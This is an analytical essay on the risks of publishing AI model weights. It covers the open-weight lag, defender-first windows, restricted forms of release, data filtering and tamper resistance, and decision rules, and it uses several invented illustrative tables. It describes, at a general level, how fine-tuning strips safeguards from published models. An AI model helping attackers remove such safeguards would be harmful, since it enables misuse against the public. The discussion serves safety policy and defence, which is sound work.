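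Only a host has records to search. If an attacker runs a published model himself, investigators may learn of it only if they seize his computer. The lack of known cases involving published models therefore doesn't mean that attackers prefer hosted ones. It is also weak evidence that published models are harmless, especially in hacking, where a victim may never find out which tools the intruder used.

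The absence of known attacks is somewhat stronger evidence in biology that published models have not raised the risk, because an attack that made many people ill would be hard to miss even if nobody knew which model had helped. But successful biological attacks by amateurs were very rare before AI, so a few years without one would be likely even if published models had doubled the risk. The case for keeping biological capabilities from amateurs depends mainly on how much harm a single successful attack could do.

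In hacking, the first harms are likely to be smaller and more frequent. Tests already show that a published model can complete a long attack on a simulated network without human help. They can't show how many small companies have networks as poorly defended as the simulated one, or how many amateurs can gain initial access.

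## How long withholding keeps a capability from attackers

Withholding a model's weights keeps its capabilities from weak attackers only until somebody else publishes the weights of a model that can do the same job. The benefit of withholding therefore depends on this delay, called the open-weight lag. If the lag is four months, withholding keeps the capability from them for four months.

### How researchers measure the lag

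Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking a newly published open-weight model, finding the first closed model that scored as well, and counting the days between the two releases. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has its own index, which combines the results of many tests. AISI's measurements cover only hacking, as do those in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch published.

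| Measurement | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | General | 64 days at release |
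| Raschka, Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | General | 175 days at release |

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty. On simulated networks, it matched only a model almost seven months older. AISI trusts the network comparison less because there are fewer networks than tasks.

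The fall from 6–10 months to 4–7 is hard to check because AISI has not published the 2025 results for each model. Barry's figure for the newer GLM-5.3 suggests that the lag in hacking ability may have stopped shrinking, though he used a different index. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

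Small differences in score can change the lag by months. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Two more points would have put it about level with GPT-5.2, which was four months old, while two fewer would have put it level with GPT-5, which was more than eight months old. Epoch's error range for K2.6 is about 148 to 159.

An open-weight model can also be only a few months behind in time but far behind the best closed model in capability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that the method measures the time lag at the level the open-weight model has reached and ignores how far ahead the best closed model is. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but it scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's main index, compared with 60 for the best closed model.

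The lag between closed and open-weight models may soon grow. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and suggested that the lag could reach nine. Chinese laboratories publish most of the best open-weight models, and the United States has made it harder for them to rent advanced chips abroad. American companies have also strengthened their defences against distillation. But nine months is a forecast, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, had a lag of about two. Its developer, Moonshot, may have done most of the training before the tighter rules took effect.

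### Why attackers may wait longer or less long

A typical capability stays closed for longer than the lag on release day, because open-weight models arrive in steps. Suppose closed models improve steadily, and a new best open-weight model is released every three months, each two months behind the closed models at release. If the newest one just fails to match some closed capability, attackers have to wait for the next, so that capability stays closed for almost five months. On average, a capability stays closed for three and a half months, which is the lag at release plus half the interval between releases.

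Developers also have their models before the public does. Raschka notes that laboratories may have privately reached the same scores earlier. If a company never releases a dangerous model, the withholding period starts when it finishes the model, and outsiders may not know that date.

A particular attacker may need more or less time than the lag, even if the lag is measured perfectly. Commey distinguishes between the difference in release dates, the time an attacker takes to get a substitute, and the time until an attack. An intelligence agency might steal the closed model a month after its release and never need the open-weight one, while a criminal syndicate might wait the full four months and then spend a few more weeks getting the published model working.

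A hobbyist who wants to run the model on his own computer may wait even longer, though paying a host to run it would be quicker. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best AI systems within a year.

How long withholding works also depends on what the attacker wants to do with the model. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in general ability when its weights came out in July 2026, but UK AISI and CAISI had just found it significantly worse at hacking than the latest closed models. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects in April, said open-weight models keep pace better on well-known benchmarks than on varied real work. He wanted researchers to find out whether these models were only six to nine months behind in hacking, or were keeping up only in other kinds of programming. If he is right about benchmarks, a general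 index understates the attacker's wait.

### What one release does to another developer's security

Suppose a company guards a private model at SL3, and the model has the same abilities as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Until 4 November 2026, a criminal syndicate might have tried to steal it for those abilities. After that date, the syndicate could download Moonshot's model instead. The company's security still protects its investment, but it no longer keeps the capability from anyone. SL3 would help prevent criminal misuse only if the private model were better than Kimi K3.1 Pro at something dangerous, such as hacking.

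Security therefore protects a model's capabilities for only a limited time, and some of that time may pass before the company's servers are secure. If the lag is four months and the company needs two months after training to bring its servers up to SL3, it gets only two months of SL3 protection. But it can then use the same servers for its next model. A company that stays ahead of the published models always has a few months' worth of capability to protect, so a short lag is a reason to have the security ready before training ends.

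Some people conclude from this that restraint by a single developer or country is futile. Lambert argues that if Americans stop building the best open-weight models, another country will build them and become the centre of the technology. Commey observes that DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 shortened whatever advantage American companies could have gained by withholding their own models.

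The other conclusion is that attackers' access depends on the most capable model any developer publishes, however cautious the others are. If five developers have equally dangerous models and each has an independent 20 percent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one will is about 67 percent.

When Amazon published Ergo on 1 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher, had already been available for 27 days. Withholding Ergo would have kept little general capability from attackers, though Ergo might still be better at particular tasks.

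On 3 December, by Raschka's count, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American one was 177 days behind. If no Chinese company had published its weights, the lag might have been about 84 days longer. Moonshot's share of that difference was probably smaller, because other Chinese companies also publish strong models. But withholding its weights would still have delayed attackers until the next-best publisher caught up.

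Closed developers and governments can also influence the lag. If restricting chips and preventing distillation slow the leading publisher, they lengthen the lag without its consent. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes combining such defences with publication. American laboratories would get protection from antitrust law so that they could cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would publish capable models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Policy would then partly determine the lag of American open-weight models, but foreign publishers could still release comparable models sooner.

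### The defender-first window

AISI describes the lag as time for people who defend computer systems to prepare. A developer can try to create this time with a defender-first window, giving selected defenders the model before releasing its weights publicly. The window gives them a head start only if they put some protection in place before it ends and before attackers get a substitute.

Commey's Proposition 5 gives the probability of this. Let μ be the rate at which a defender deploys protection, so that deployment takes 1/μ years on average. Let λ be the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the window in years. The probability that protection comes first is

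μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that the defender would finish before the attackers if the window never closed. The second is the chance that either side finishes before it closes. In Commey's example, the window lasts a year, μ is 0.5, so the defender needs two years on average, and λ is 4, so attackers need three months on average. The first factor is 0.5/4.5, or about 0.111, and the second is 1 − e^(−4.5), or about 0.989. Multiplying them gives about an 11 percent chance that protection comes first.

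A longer window would hardly help. Even if the developer never published the model, the probability could not exceed one in nine, because attackers usually find a substitute long before the defender is ready. The table shows how much more the probability would rise with a faster defender. Its last row uses the rates from Commey's main illustration, 2.5 for defenders and 0.95 for attackers.

| Defender's average time | Attackers' average time | Three-month window | One-year window | No end date |
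|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | Three months | 8% | 11% | 11% |
| Three months | Three months | 43% | 50% | 50% |
| One month | Three months | 74% | 75% | 75% |
| About five months | About a year | 42% | 70% | 72% |

The average wait of three months in Commey's pessimistic example is close to the present lag in general ability. If attackers rely on other developers' releases, the example is realistic about attackers, and the main uncertainty is how quickly defenders work.

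There is little evidence on that. Commey describes Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the White House announced in July 2026 to check flaws found with AI and pass them to government and infrastructure defenders. It had begun to receive reports, but the announcement didn't give the time needed to fix a flaw. Lambert asks how much of the most important software people could repair with months of private access to Mythos, and which flaws nobody will ever repair. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous capabilities, says a hospital, unlike a ransomware crew, cannot change tactics in a week.

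A fix also doesn't protect users until they receive it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that an open-weight model could turn security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users received the update. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so a defender who counts a flaw as fixed once the fix is written will overestimate μ.

The formula also covers only one representative defender. A software company that receives the model early may repair its product in weeks, while thousands of hospitals take a year to install the repair. Commey also leaves out leaks. A recipient could pass the weights to attackers, and having more recipients makes that more likely. He recommends tying the release to results, such as tested fixes and protected systems, rather than to a date. That makes sense if the developer controls the only copy of the capability. If a rival is about to publish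 an equally capable model, defenders have only until that release to prepare.

### The time from announcement to weights

Developers have waited very different lengths of time between announcing a model and publishing its weights. OpenAI took 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019, after releasing smaller versions in stages. Moonshot took 11 days with Kimi K3. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss the same day it announced the model, as DeepSeek did with R1.

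Even a long delay in releasing the weights gives defenders no exclusive head start if attackers can use the model in the meantime. Anyone could use K3 on Moonshot's servers from the first day, so the 11-day wait for the weights delayed only private copies and fine-tuning. The wait did give the British and American institutes time to test K3 and publish their results four days before the weights came out.

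If selected defenders had instead had exclusive access in each case, their chance of a head start at the rates in Commey's main illustration would have been about 7 percent with K3's interval and 66 percent with GPT-2's. It would have been zero with gpt-oss, though an interval matters less for a model that its developer has tested and found not dangerous enough to need one.

Delays before open-weight release seem to be getting longer, but mostly for reasons other than helping defenders. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on a study by the analyst firm RedMonk, the reasons are shifting from safety reviews to commercial decisions. RedMonk gives Llama 3.1 a delay of 96 days, whereas Commey counts it as a same-day release. They probably use different starting dates, since Meta had said 96 days before the release that it was still training a larger Llama model.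 Comparing such figures therefore requires checking whether each one counts from a preview, a formal announcement or hosted access.

### Would a lag of a year or two be enough?

Some people think a long enough lag would allow both safety and openness. *Thoughts on open source AI*, an essay written when Llama 2 was a leading open-weight model, describes a scenario in which published models always stay two years behind the best closed one. Society uses the closed model to detect attacks and strengthen its defences, so by the time people can download a model, it can no longer do much harm. The argument assumes that the closed model is trustworthy and that defenders use it.

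The essay turns this into a rule modelled on how security researchers disclose flaws. When Google found a way to break SHA-1, a widely used method of checking that data is unaltered, it waited 90 days before publishing the details. A developer would have to identify the new harms its model makes possible, disclose them, and help others prepare before releasing the model. Unlike Google, it could not set a deadline, and would have to wait even if preparation took ten years.

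One reader objected that this would amount to a ban, because nobody would have a strong incentive to finish the defences or certify them as adequate. The essay suggests fining companies that delay. It also acknowledges the deeper problem that evaluators may miss dangers that millions of users later find. Its author endorsed the proposal only about 50 percent.

A lag of almost two years was realistic then. The essay judged Llama 2 slightly worse than GPT-3.5, which was 20 months old. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4. It also found that DeepSeek-R1 arrived only four months after the first closed reasoning models, though it didn't fully catch up with them. The latest measurements of the lag range from about two to seven months.

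Lambert would accept a shorter delay. In April 2026 he called a delay of 6 to 18 months "a total blessing", because it lets people watch what the best systems can do while an open ecosystem thrives. He counts from when a closed laboratory has the capability, so his figures can't be compared directly with lags between public releases. The lag in hacking may just reach his six-month minimum. The general lag probably doesn't, unless companies keep their models private for several months before releasing them.

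Whether any of these periods is long enough depends on how quickly defenders finish deployment. In the next table, attackers are assumed to get the capability exactly when the lag ends. Deployment follows Commey's assumption, so a defender who takes *m* months on average has finished within *L* months with probability 1 − e^(−*L*/*m*).

| Lag | Defender who averages three months | Defender who averages two years |
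|---|---|---|
| 64 days | 50% | 8% |
| Four months | 74% | 15% |
| Seven months | 90% | 25% |
| One year | 98% | 39% |
| Two years | Over 99% | 63% |

A seven-month lag protects a software company that repairs its own products quickly nearly as well as a year would. An organisation that makes repairs slowly still faces a substantial risk even with a two-year lag, so it would gain more from faster repairs than from a somewhat longer lag. In biology, Amodei expects a defence to take years even in the best case, so a two-year lag might end before one was ready to deploy.

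A government that wanted a two-year lag could require its own developers to wait that long before publishing. If foreign developers published equally capable models after four months, the rule would delay domestic releases by another 20 months without keeping those capabilities from attackers any longer.

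## Forms of release that exclude some attackers

Delaying publication of the weights excludes attackers only until the delay ends. A developer can instead choose a form of release that gives some people access and excludes others for as long as its controls work. These forms differ in who can obtain the weights, who can only use the model, and which failures would give more people access.

### From hosted access to publication

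The table assumes that the developer protects its own copy at SL3 and that each customer or recipient protects its copy at SL2.

| Form of release | Who can obtain the weights | Who can only use the model | What would widen access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | OC4 and OC5, by theft | Anyone with an account, including OC1 | Theft or a leak; safeguards that fail |
| Hosted access for verified users | OC4 and OC5, by theft | People who pass the checks | Stolen accounts, false identities |
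| Weights on a customer's premises | OC3 and above, by theft from the customer | The customer's staff | A break-in or a dishonest employee at any customer |
| Weights for vetted recipients | The recipients; OC3 and above, by theft from them | People the recipients let in | One recipient passing on the file |
| Published weights without some dangerous knowledge | Everyone | People who pay a host because they lack the hardware | Somebody restoring the knowledge and sharing the result |
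| Plain publication | Everyone | The same | Nothing, since everyone already has access |

Under hosted access, an amateur can use the model but probably can't steal it. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model without receiving the weights. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), this kind of access allows more misuse than ordinary hosted access but carries less risk than releasing the weights, because the provider can still monitor customers and cut them off. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, runs such a service itself.

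Verification keeps most OC1 and OC2 attackers from using the model at all. But people's credentials can be as poor a guide to the harm they would do as their skill at theft. A radicalised graduate student in microbiology may pass because he has a university address and a plausible reason to ask about viruses, while a volunteer who maintains free software from home may be turned away. If the provider lets in the wrong person, it at least has a record of what he did and can close his account.

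A hospital that can't send patient data to an outside company may want the weights on its own machines. If the developer provides them, the model is only as secure as its least secure copy, so a criminal syndicate that couldn't steal the weights from the developer might be able to steal them from the hospital.

Technical measures could in principle let a customer run a model without being able to copy it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, reviewed three such measures as possible steps before a full release. Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips, but Casper and colleagues think it could help only in niche uses. Split deployment keeps part of the model on the developer's servers. This slows the model down, and nobody knows how large the private part has to be to stop attackers from reconstructing it.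 Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it can't read, but existing tools can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

Giving the weights to vetted recipients lets outside researchers study a model's inner workings, which ordinary hosted access does not. But a single leak can have the same effect as publishing the weights. The language model that leaked in March 2023 did so after Meta had shared it with approved researchers. If each recipient independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18 percent with 20 recipients and 63 percent with 100. A developer that wants to keep the weights from amateurs therefore has to limit the number of recipients, which means fewer researchers can study the model.

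### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't control who has them, but it can try to leave the dangerous ability out. One way is to filter the text used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, to prevent the model from learning the ability. Ordinary refusals don't remove it, because the knowledge is still in the weights.

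O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. A program searched the documents for terms associated with dangerous biology. The simplest filter discarded every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. In another version, a second program read the documents flagged in the data for the final stage of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model.

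The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons work but not itself dangerous. The filtered models scored much lower, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. When the researchers then trained the models on the missing subject, the filtered models were substantially resistant to learning it for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

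But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining filtering with other defences, though none of the defences they tested withstood every attack. Their models were also far smaller than the best published ones, and questions about related biology are only an indirect test of whether a model can help with a weapon.

Results were less encouraging for protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, left viral proteins out of the training data. The models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins but stayed about as good with other proteins, and the effect was larger in larger models. However, the researchers could restore the lost performance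 with modest resources, even in the largest model they trained. This is a serious weakness because developers usually publish the weights of specialised biology models and have relied mainly on filtering to make them safer.

Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that it is most effective when a developer removes a whole scientific field. It does little to change simple tendencies, such as a willingness to answer harmful requests, or to remove narrow topics. A filter OpenAI used for gpt-oss seems to have been ineffective. The reviewers can't say exactly why results differ, partly because developers often don't report how much data they removed. A developer may also have to complete an expensive training run before discovering that its filter failed.

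Thinking Machines suggests that biology may be well suited to filtering because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific experimental findings that a model learns from specific documents. It admits that a capable model might work out some of these findings by general reasoning. Hacking is probably harder to filter because attacking and defending a system require overlapping skills. Removing those skills could make the model useless to the defenders whose needs were a main reason for publishing it.

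### Training a model to resist alteration

Developers can also train a model so that later fine-tuning has less effect, which is called tamper resistance. Casper and colleagues write that the inventors of such methods often report resistance to thousands of hostile training examples, but that the best methods hold for only several hundred steps when other researchers test them. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

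Enough training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal too expensive or difficult for most attackers. Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of training steps may be quick and cheap. An attacker would also need suitable training data, but nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, got better results by building the resistance into pretraining. They filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. In a model with about a billion weights, restoring the medical knowledge took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. In their smallest model, it took about three times as much.

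The method's advantage grows with model size, which is promising, but Kimi K3 has about 2,700 times as many weights as the largest model tested. Twenty times a small amount may also still be small, since the medical text needed to restore the knowledge was only about one ten-thousandth of the pretraining text.

This level of resistance might stop an OC1 attacker who has never trained a model. But amateurs can download a copy in which a professional team has restored the ability. A developer that worries only about amateurs therefore still needs a safeguard that can withstand the most capable group willing to share its work.

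Maiwald and colleagues describe related methods that confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights during training. The developer could then publish the model without that part and keep the full version for trusted users, though the full version would still need protection from theft. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated these methods only at small scale.

### When removable safeguards are worth having

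If safeguards in published weights are so easy to remove, a developer might wonder whether to include them at all. Commey compares two releases of the same model, one with default safeguards and one with minimal restrictions. He assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards, so these affect only opportunistic attackers and legitimate users. The safeguarded release is better when

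(δ*m* − *fp* + Δ*b*)/ρ + Δ*I* > 0.

Here *m* is the yearly harm from opportunistic misuse without safeguards, and δ is the share of it that safeguards deter. Defenders using the unrestricted model would prevent harm *p* each year, and safeguards that hinder them reduce this by a share *f*. The change in other yearly benefits is Δ*b*, the discount rate is ρ, and the reduction in one-time, irreversible losses is Δ*I*.

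In Commey's illustration, opportunistic misuse would do 0.62 of harm a year without safeguards. Safeguards deter 62 percent of it, which prevents about 0.38 of harm. If we set the benefit to defenders, *p*, at 1.50, which fits his other values, safeguards reduce it by 13 percent, or about 0.20. They also reduce other benefits by 0.06. The net gain is therefore about 0.13 a year, before counting any reduction in irreversible losses. On these figures, safeguards are worth having if they deter more than about 41 percent of opportunistic misuse.

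Safeguards built into an open-weight model may not deter attackers much, because copies of popular models without them appear within days and an amateur who searches for one will probably find it. A defender whose work the safeguards block can download the same copy, so easy removal reduces the drawbacks of safeguards as well as their benefits. Safeguards can still stop people who act on impulse and don't search, and Tse and colleagues add that screening programs released with a model help prevent accidental misuse.

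Commey's result can help a developer decide which version to publish. It doesn't show that publishing either version is better than hosted access.

### Three proposals for choosing a form of release

In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research organisation, propose matching a model's openness to the evidence that it is safe. Most models could remain open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as they now apply for access to sensitive medical databases. Others could work with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them the weights. If no form of release were safe, the developer would not release the model.

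Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests, because one company can currently release a model that another would consider too dangerous. In an opinion article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel suggest that access to some weights might also depend on the intended use. That would be hard to enforce after a download. Their report mentions that Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes despite a ban in the licence.

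Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages and choosing the most open form the evidence supports at each one. A developer might begin with hosted access for a few people, then let vetted defenders fine-tune the model, let vetted safety researchers examine its inner workings, and offer the public monitored access. It would publish the weights last, if at all. Each stage is supposed to reveal how people misuse the model and give defenders time to prepare, as a defender-first window does.

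The company published its own Inkling models after concluding that they would probably not add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests. These versions were no more dangerous than comparable models that people could already download. Casper and colleagues knew of only one earlier frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such fine-tuning tests before release.

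But Inkling was an easy case, since stronger models were already public. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it hasn't yet decided what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage or what should stop it. Without such criteria, a developer under commercial pressure can always decide that the evidence is good enough.

Tse and colleagues assign forms of release to the green, yellow and red zones of the earlier framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. A developer may publish a green-zone model only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and copies that others have altered. A yellow-zone model calls for staged release, hosted access, or downloads restricted to approved users. The developer suspends the release of a red-zone model until it has re-evaluated the model.

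The zone depends partly on how well society can withstand the harm, so a model can move from yellow to green as defences improve. Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.AI, which developed the model and wrote the open-weight framework with Concordia AI, first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered the model through an API. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The earlier stages excluded attackers for a time, but anyone could obtain the model once the weights were published.

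The three proposals differ most over models that are too dangerous to publish today. Özcan and colleagues accept that most of the world may never get access to some models. Thinking Machines, like Tse and colleagues, puts more weight on reconsidering whether to publish as circumstances change. All three proposals still require someone to decide when publication is acceptable.

### Two decision rules applied to one model

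One possible rule, which follows from the argument from attacker tiers, is to publish a model only if it would be acceptable to leave it unsecured. The green zone comes close to this no-security rule. A net-benefit rule would instead allow publication only if the benefits outweigh the added harm across all actors, as in Commey's comparison and Google's exception for open release.

Let *H* be the yearly harm that publication would add, compared with keeping the model entirely private, and let *B* be the yearly benefits of publication. Let *T* be the most added harm a regulator would accept from a model that nobody guards. The no-security rule allows publication when *H* ≤ *T*, and the net-benefit rule allows it when *B* > *H*.

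Suppose a new model can take over a small company's network in eight out of ten attempts. The next table applies both rules in four situations, with *T* set at $10 million a year. All the figures are invented and are in millions of dollars a year, with irreversible losses converted to a yearly equivalent.

| Situation | Harm by amateurs | Harm by criminal groups | Harm by states | Irreversible losses | *H* | *B* | No-security rule | Net-benefit rule |
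|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public model is comparable | 60 | 25 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 70 | Withhold | Withhold |
| Defenders have had six months to repair systems | 25 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 40 | 60 | Withhold | Publish |
| A rival has published an equal model | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 15 | Publish | Publish |
| A rival has published a better, cheaper model | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | Publish | Withhold |

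The rules agree when the harm is large and greater than the benefits, or small and less than the benefits. They disagree when the harm is large but the benefits are larger, because the no-security rule doesn't count benefits. They also disagree when the model adds too little harm for anyone to need to guard it, but provides even less benefit. So neither rule is always stricter than the other.

The third result depends on measuring the harm the model *adds*. Someone who applied the no-security rule to all the harm people could do with the model would still withhold it, even though attackers could use the rival's model instead.

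Errors in the estimates also affect the rules differently. If the true harm in the second situation is $80 million instead of $40 million, publication does more harm than good, and a developer that relied on the net-benefit rule can't take the model back. A developer following the no-security rule would have withheld the model at either figure, but if the $40 million estimate is right, withholding it loses $20 million a year in net benefits.

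Some of those benefits may be available without publication. Suppose that in the second situation, hosted access for verified users would bring $30 million in benefits and cause $5 million in harm. Its net benefit would be $25 million, compared with $20 million for publication. Publishing the weights instead would add $30 million in benefits but $35 million in harm, so publication would also fail the net-benefit rule if the alternative were verified access rather than keeping the model private.
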